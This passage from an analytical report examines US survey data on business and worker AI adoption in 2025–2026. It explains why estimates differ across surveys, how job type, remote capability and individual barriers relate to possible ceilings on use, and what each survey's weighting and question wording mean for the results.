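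| Surveys covering two-week periods that ended | Average share of businesses using AI (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| November 16, 2025 to January 25, 2026 | 17.9 | – |
| February 8 to April 19, 2026 | 18.9 | +1.0 |
| May 3 to July 12, 2026 | 20.8 | +1.9 |
| July 26 to October 4, 2026 | 23.3 | +2.5 |

The last row comes from a new sample of businesses, which the bureau introduced in late July. The new sample probably did not cause the increase, because its first result was 21.8% and the old sample's last was 21.5%.

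Businesses also predicted this growth fairly well. At the end of 2025, about 21% expected to be using AI within six months, and 21.7% were using it in late June 2026. If adoption paused that fall, most businesses that planned to start using AI do not seem to have dropped those plans.

The Census Bureau's results are closer to Gallup's separate measure of organizational integration than to its total, which grew more slowly as 2026 went on. Organizational integration also grew quickly in the spring and summer, and faster than employees' own use.

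The latest rate is 25.0%, for the two weeks ending November 1, 2026, but the question's wording had recently changed again. After an executive order renamed AI, the bureau began asking on October 19 about "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. The first result with the new wording was 24.2%, slightly below the last result with the old wording. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported that 13.9% of businesses answered "do not know" after the change, compared with the 10% to 11% that Allen found in late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase, but small changes around October 2026 are a poor basis for judging whether growth has slowed.

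### Why the levels differ

Depending on the survey, 18%, 41% or 78% of the American economy used AI at the end of 2025. Allen attributes most of the difference to what each survey counts. If 1,000 of a hospital's 5,000 employees use AI, the Census Bureau counts the hospital as one business that uses AI, with the same weight as a bakery with three employees. The RPS is designed to count the 1,000 users. The Survey of Business Uncertainty weights each firm by its employment, so it counts all 5,000 employees as working for a firm that has adopted AI.

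Weighting makes a large difference because most businesses are small but most employees work for large ones. According to Allen, firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms and employ 56% of workers. They are also the most likely to use AI.

However, weighting explains less of the gap between 18% and 78% than this suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that weighting the bureau's results by employment raises the rate from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 percentage points. No weighting by firm size could close the rest, because an average can't exceed the highest rate among the groups it combines, and only about 30% of the largest firms reported using AI in early 2026.

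Differences in the questions probably explain much of the remaining gap. The Survey of Business Uncertainty gives executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and image processing. A manufacturer with one automated inspection camera may select one of these but answer no when the Census Bureau asks about AI in general. Allen also suggests that businesses may take the Census Bureau's question to mean substantial use, because the bureau designed the survey to measure substantial use. For large language models alone, the executives' figure falls from 78% to 54%, much closer to the 41% of workers in the RPS.

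The 78% is also far above the 38% of employees who told Gallup their organization had integrated AI, even allowing for those who did not know. An executive may know about a system that most employees never see, or count a tool that only one department uses. Allen treats the executives' figure as an upper limit on how many workers could have access to AI.

Whether a firm has adopted AI is also a poor measure of how much it uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the businesses that used AI did so in three or fewer functions, such as sales. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

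### Which differences can distort trends

A constant difference in level does not distort a trend, but several of the differences Allen describes can change over time.

How a survey weights firms matters most when large and small firms adopt AI at different speeds. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Willison's averages show adoption among firms with at least 250 employees rising from about 30% in February to 41% in October. Because these firms are 0.9% of all firms, that rise adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the share of businesses that use AI, but it adds about six points when firms are weighted by employment. The Census Bureau's headline rate could therefore be nearly flat while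 AI was spreading to the workplaces of millions of people.

Changes in what people recognize as AI can distort Gallup's survey and the other surveys of workers. The RPS names examples such as ChatGPT, which may lead people to think mainly of chatbots and overlook AI built into ordinary office programs. Changes in the question cause more obvious breaks in the results, as in November 2025.

Like the results of Gallup's question about employers, the Census Bureau's rate could rise without any new adoption if some of the one in ten businesses that did not know whether they used AI learned that they did. Questions about workers' own use have less of this problem because people usually know whether they have used a chatbot.

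Finally, Allen points out that the pressure on employees has probably shifted from hiding AI use to reporting it. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, some may have hidden their use because their employers worried about security. By 2025, executives had reasons to say that their firms used AI, and employees may have felt the same pressure. This shift would exaggerate growth over several years in all the surveys, including Gallup's. It would have to be very sudden to explain the RPS's 3.4-point rise in a single quarter. It would also make a flat quarter less likely.

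## Who does not use AI at work, and whether there is a ceiling

In August 2026, 47% of US employees still used AI at work no more than once a year. If most of them have jobs where AI is little help, or don't want to use it, total use will soon reach a ceiling. In the January release, Kemp suggested that differences between types of jobs might help explain the slowdown.

### Desk jobs and other jobs

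Gallup calls a job *remote-capable* if the person who holds it says they could reasonably do it remotely. Most of these are desk jobs. An accountant who goes to the office every day has a remote-capable job, but a forklift driver does not. The table shows Kemp's figures as percentages of the employees in each group.

| | Remote-capable jobs | Other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Total users, Q2 2023 | 28 | 15 |
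| Total users, Q4 2025 | 66 | 32 |
| Frequent users, Q2 2023 | 13 | 8 |
| Frequent users, Q4 2025 | 40 | 17 |
| Daily users, Q4 2025 | 19 | 7 |

Total AI use more than doubled in both remote-capable and other jobs. In remote-capable jobs, frequent users also rose from 46% to 61% of all users. In other jobs they stayed at 53%, so the typical user there probably used AI no more often than in 2023.

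Total use was also higher among leaders (69%) than among managers (55%) or individual contributors (40%). Kemp said this was partly because leaders more often hold remote-capable jobs.

These percentages also reveal roughly how many employees have remote-capable jobs. If r is their share of the workforce, the rates for the two groups must combine to give the national figure of 46%:

66r + 32(1 − r) = 46

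This gives r = 14/34, or about 41%, though rounding in the published figures means it could be anywhere from 38% to 44%. The same calculation gives 39% for frequent use and 42% for daily use, so the three results are similar.

Gallup's *Hybrid Work and Productivity* gives a higher figure, "roughly half" of the workforce. If the share were exactly half, total use would have been 49%. Some of the difference may be because Gallup's work on hybrid jobs focuses on full-time employees, while its AI surveys include part-time workers, who probably hold fewer desk jobs.

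If 41% of employees had remote-capable jobs at the end of 2025, those in such jobs who rarely or never used AI made up 14% of the workforce, and those in other jobs who rarely or never used it made up 40%. About three-quarters of the employees who rarely or never used AI therefore had jobs they could not do remotely.

### A ceiling set by the type of job

If AI use in jobs that are not remote-capable could never rise above 32%, total use would stop at 60% even if everyone in a remote-capable job used AI. If only 80% of those workers ever did, total use would stop at 52%, the level Gallup found in May 2026. So such a ceiling could produce a plateau close to the current level.

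But it would also have required AI use in remote-capable jobs to grow very fast during 2026. Because those jobs are about 41% of the total, each one-point rise in national use would have required a rise of about 2.4 points among the people who hold them. To match Gallup's national results, use in remote-capable jobs would have had to climb from 66% to about 76% in February, 81% in May and 83% in August. It had risen by an average of only 3.8 points a quarter since 2023. The August figure would also be higher than the 77% use in the technology industry at the end of 2025. If half of all jobs are remote-capable, the required figure for August is 80%, which is only slightly more plausible.

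More likely, use grew in other jobs too. If use in remote-capable jobs had kept rising by 3.8 points a quarter, it would have reached about 77% by August and added 4.7 points to the national total. The remaining 2.3 points would have had to come from other jobs, where use would have risen from 32% to about 36%. This is an estimate because Gallup's releases on its 2026 surveys do not include a newer breakdown by remote capability.

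Gallup's newer figures by rank cover only frequent use, which rose three points among individual contributors in the first half of 2026. Individual contributors probably make up between 60% and 79% of employees, since total use among everyone else must average between 55% and 69%. Their rise therefore accounts for roughly half of the four-point national rise in frequent use. But rank is a poor substitute for knowing whether a job can be done remotely, because individual contributors include both programmers and cashiers.

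Daily use may have a much lower ceiling outside office work, since in August Gallup still found it at 17% or less in most industries.

### Why people with access to AI don't use it

Gallup's February 2026 survey asked employees what keeps them from using AI. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace: What Separates Adopters and Holdouts* compares the answers of employees who do not use AI with those of employees who use it infrequently. Both groups work for organizations that make AI available. The table shows the percentage of each group that gave each reason.

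| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46 | 36 | 10 |
| Concerned about privacy, security or compliance | 43 | 38 | 5 |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43 | 25 | 18 |
| Do not believe AI can help with their work | 39 | 22 | 17 |

Rachyl Jones (2026), in the Semafor article *Why your employees aren't using AI*, reported from the same data that employees also feared being replaced or felt unprepared.

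The bottom row is the most relevant to a ceiling set by the type of job. Fewer than half of non-users, 39%, said that AI could not help with their work. In January, Kemp had called lack of usefulness the most common barrier to individual use, but non-users in this survey gave each of the other three reasons more often. Users and non-users differ most on ethical objections and doubts about usefulness, which is why Kemp sees these as the main barriers to starting. Privacy concerns are nearly as common among users as among non-users, so they may limit how often people use AI more than whether they use it.

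But this comparison leaves out most non-users. In February, 41% of employees said their organization had integrated AI. Where organizations made AI available, 46% of individual contributors used it frequently (at least a few times a week), the lowest rate at any rank. If both figures describe the same organizations, at most 22% of all employees had access to AI but did not use it frequently. Gallup did not count half of all employees as AI users at the time, so more than half of these non-users must have worked for organizations that had not introduced AI, or not known whether theirs had. In the third quarter of 2025, Gallup found that 26% of individual contributors did not know, compared with 7% of leaders.

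People without access to AI may have less use for it on average, since employers have little reason to buy it for work it can't help with. The 39% figure could therefore understate the share of all non-users who see no use for AI. But some people without access would probably use AI if their employers provided it, as more employers have done since February.

Training or better tools could remove some of the obstacles. An employer can buy a chatbot service that keeps its data private and tell employees what they may enter into it. People who doubt that AI is useful may become less doubtful when they see a colleague use it for the same work, or when it makes fewer mistakes. Bloch, a lawyer quoted by Fortune, found that AI made up information when she tried it for legal research, even in tools designed for lawyers. A more reliable tool might change her mind. But some workers, such as cleaners,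 may be right that a chatbot is of no use in their jobs.

A preference for current ways of working is harder to classify. Some people may have it because AI does not yet save them enough time to be worth learning, which a better tool could change. Others may like their work as it is. Ethical objections are the least likely to change with training or better tools, and an objection to AI replacing workers could grow stronger as AI improves. Kemp does not report what the objections were. A quarter of infrequent users said they were ethically opposed to AI, so such objections don't always prevent use.

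The percentages for the four reasons add up to 171, so non-users gave at least 1.7 of them on average. Removing one obstacle would therefore often leave another.

These answers give a second rough estimate of a ceiling if we assume that nobody who objects to AI on ethical grounds or sees no use for it will ever use it, and that these reasons are as common among all non-users as among those with access. Together, the two groups make up between 43% and 82% of non-users, depending on how much they overlap. Since 47% of employees were outside Gallup's total for AI users in August, the ceiling would be between 61% and 80%. It would be lower if people without access have less use for AI, and higher if some people change their minds.

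### Managers and existing systems

If employers could persuade many more people to use AI, we could learn little about a ceiling from current rates. Gallup's running page on AI calls manager support the "strongest driver of widespread adoption". The evidence is a comparison between employees who strongly agree with a statement about their workplace and all those who don't. The table shows the percentage of each group who use AI frequently, in organizations that make AI available.

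| Statement | Strongly agree | Do not strongly agree |
|---|---|---|
| AI fits well with the systems and processes I use | 88 | 55 |
| My manager actively supports using AI | 78 | 44 |
| My organization supports experimenting with AI | 72 | 44 |
| My organization has clear AI policies | 68 | 47 |

These gaps are large, but they do not show that manager support or a better fit causes people to use AI more. Using AI more may instead lead people to see more support and a better fit. Someone who uses AI every day has more chances to notice a manager's encouragement and more time to make AI work with other software. A manager may also start supporting AI because the team already uses it.

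The type of job could produce a gap even if managers had no effect. Suppose a hypothetical company has 100 office workers, 70% of whom use AI frequently, and 100 warehouse workers, 20% of whom do. Sixty of the office workers and 20 of the warehouse workers have supportive managers, but support makes no difference to AI use within either group. Of the 80 employees with supportive managers, 46 use AI frequently, or 58%. Of the other 120, 44 do, or 37%. This 21-point gap exists because office workers are more likely both to use AI frequently and to have supportive managers.

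In Gallup's May survey, employees who used AI for more purposes were more likely to say it made them productive. Kemp similarly cautioned in the release that people who see more value in AI may look for more ways to use it, and that some jobs offer more opportunities to do so. The same caution applies to manager support.

The figures for fit with existing systems have a further problem. In these organizations, 46% of individual contributors, 52% of managers and 67% of leaders used AI frequently, so the overall rate was probably about 50%. The table shows higher rates for both groups, 88% and 55%, so the two groups cannot include all the same employees unless leaders were an implausibly large share of them. Perhaps few non-users answered the question, since people who have never used AI at work can't easily judge how well it fits. In that case, the comparison is better evidence of who uses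 AI often than of who starts using it.

An employer could test the effect of support by training the managers of randomly chosen teams first and comparing those teams with the rest. Makridis followed the same workers over time, which is a weaker test. It rules out lasting differences between people as an explanation, but not other changes that happen at the same time, such as a company introducing better tools in the same month that its managers begin to encourage AI use.

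### Differences between people who do similar work

If the type of job set a firm limit on AI use, most workers in the same occupation should be alike in whether they use it. Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher examined this in their Equitable Growth working paper, using four rounds of the Real-Time Population Survey from August 2025 to May 2026. They asked workers for their occupation and showed them up to ten of its most important tasks, taken from a government database. Workers selected the tasks they did (4.7 on average) and those for which they regularly used generative AI.

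Bick and colleagues describe generative AI adoption as "widespread but shallow". More than 80% of workers were in occupations with adoption rates above 20%, but only about 16% were in occupations with rates above 70%. About 41% were in occupations with rates between 20% and 50%.

Adoption was lower for individual tasks. The highest rate was 61%, among workers who read documents to gather technical information. Nobody in the sample used generative AI to drive trucks or collect biological specimens from patients. But someone counts as a user if they use AI for any part of their job, so even mostly manual occupations had some users, including 14% of janitors and 11% of maids and housekeepers. Gallup's total uses a similarly broad definition.

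Occupation explained less than 20% of the variation in which workers used generative AI, so a person's job alone is a poor guide to whether they use it. Differences between jobs can still be large. The measure would reach 100% only if everyone in some occupations used AI and nobody in the others did. By the same measure, the 34-point gap between remote-capable and other jobs in Gallup's survey explains only about 11% of the variation.

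Many desk workers also used AI less than their tasks would suggest. Bick and colleagues predicted adoption using other researchers' scores for the share of each occupation's tasks in which AI with GPT-4's abilities could at least double productivity. The most generous version of the scores explained about half of the differences in adoption between occupations. The table shows some of the largest gaps between predicted and actual adoption.

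| Occupation | Predicted use (%) | Actual use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54 | 8 |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61 | 17 |
| Bank tellers | 52 | 18 |
| Customer service representatives | 61 | 30 |
| Chief executives | 52 | 80 |
| Construction equipment operators | 20 | 61 |

Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may have limited technical skills or little incentive to use AI, and that rules on confidential data may prevent them from using it. They attribute unexpectedly high use in some other occupations partly to autonomy, since people who decide how to do their own work can start using a tool without asking permission. That explanation is plausible for chief executives, but the high use among construction equipment operators should be treated with more caution. The list includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents,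 which means a margin of error of more than 20 points. Respondents also come from a commercial online panel, so manual workers in the survey may be more comfortable with computers than their coworkers.

The paper uses a simple model to explain why people who do the same task make different choices. A worker uses generative AI for a task if the gain in productivity, g, is greater than the cost of adopting it:

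g > μ + ξ + ε

The first barrier, μ, affects everyone who does the task. Rules about confidential data are one example. The second, ξ, depends on the worker's skills, beliefs and experience. The last, ε, covers anything else that makes AI harder for that worker to use for that task. In this model, a ceiling is fixed only if none of the terms change. Better AI increases g, software that protects private data can reduce μ, and experience can reduce ξ.

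Whether a worker used AI for a task depended much more on the worker than on the task. The task alone explained 11% of the variation in use. Adding age, sex, race and education raised this only to 13%, but allowing each worker their own general tendency to use AI raised it to 44%. That tendency could reflect personal attitudes or the employer, since someone whose company blocks chatbots will report no use for any task.

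Experience may explain part of it. Workers with at least six months' experience of generative AI used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, after adjusting for occupation and the number of tasks they did. Keener people may have adopted it earlier, so Bick and colleagues ran a second test that depends less on a worker's own enthusiasm. They predicted each worker's AI use from how often other people used it for the same tasks. A 10-point increase in use across a worker's other tasks raised use for a given task by five to seven points. However, the test compares workers within broad occupational groups, because people in the same detailed occupation do tasks too similar for it to work. Some of the effect could come from keener people choosing occupations with tasks better suited to AI.

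Learning of this kind would mainly deepen use among people who have already started. It could also bring in new users if they learn at home, although Bick and colleagues tested only whether use at work leads to use at home. In May 2026, 55% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI outside work and 45% of workers used it for their jobs, so some people who don't use AI at work probably already know how to use it.

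The variation in use within occupations suggests that a ceiling set by job type would be well above current use. Suppose that adoption stayed the same in occupations where it is now below 20% and rose to 75% in all the others, a typical rate for the highest group today. About 64% of workers would then use generative AI for their jobs, 19 percentage points more than in May 2026. The figure could be lower if confidentiality rules continue to bar clerical workers from using AI, or higher if tools for manual and in-person work improve.
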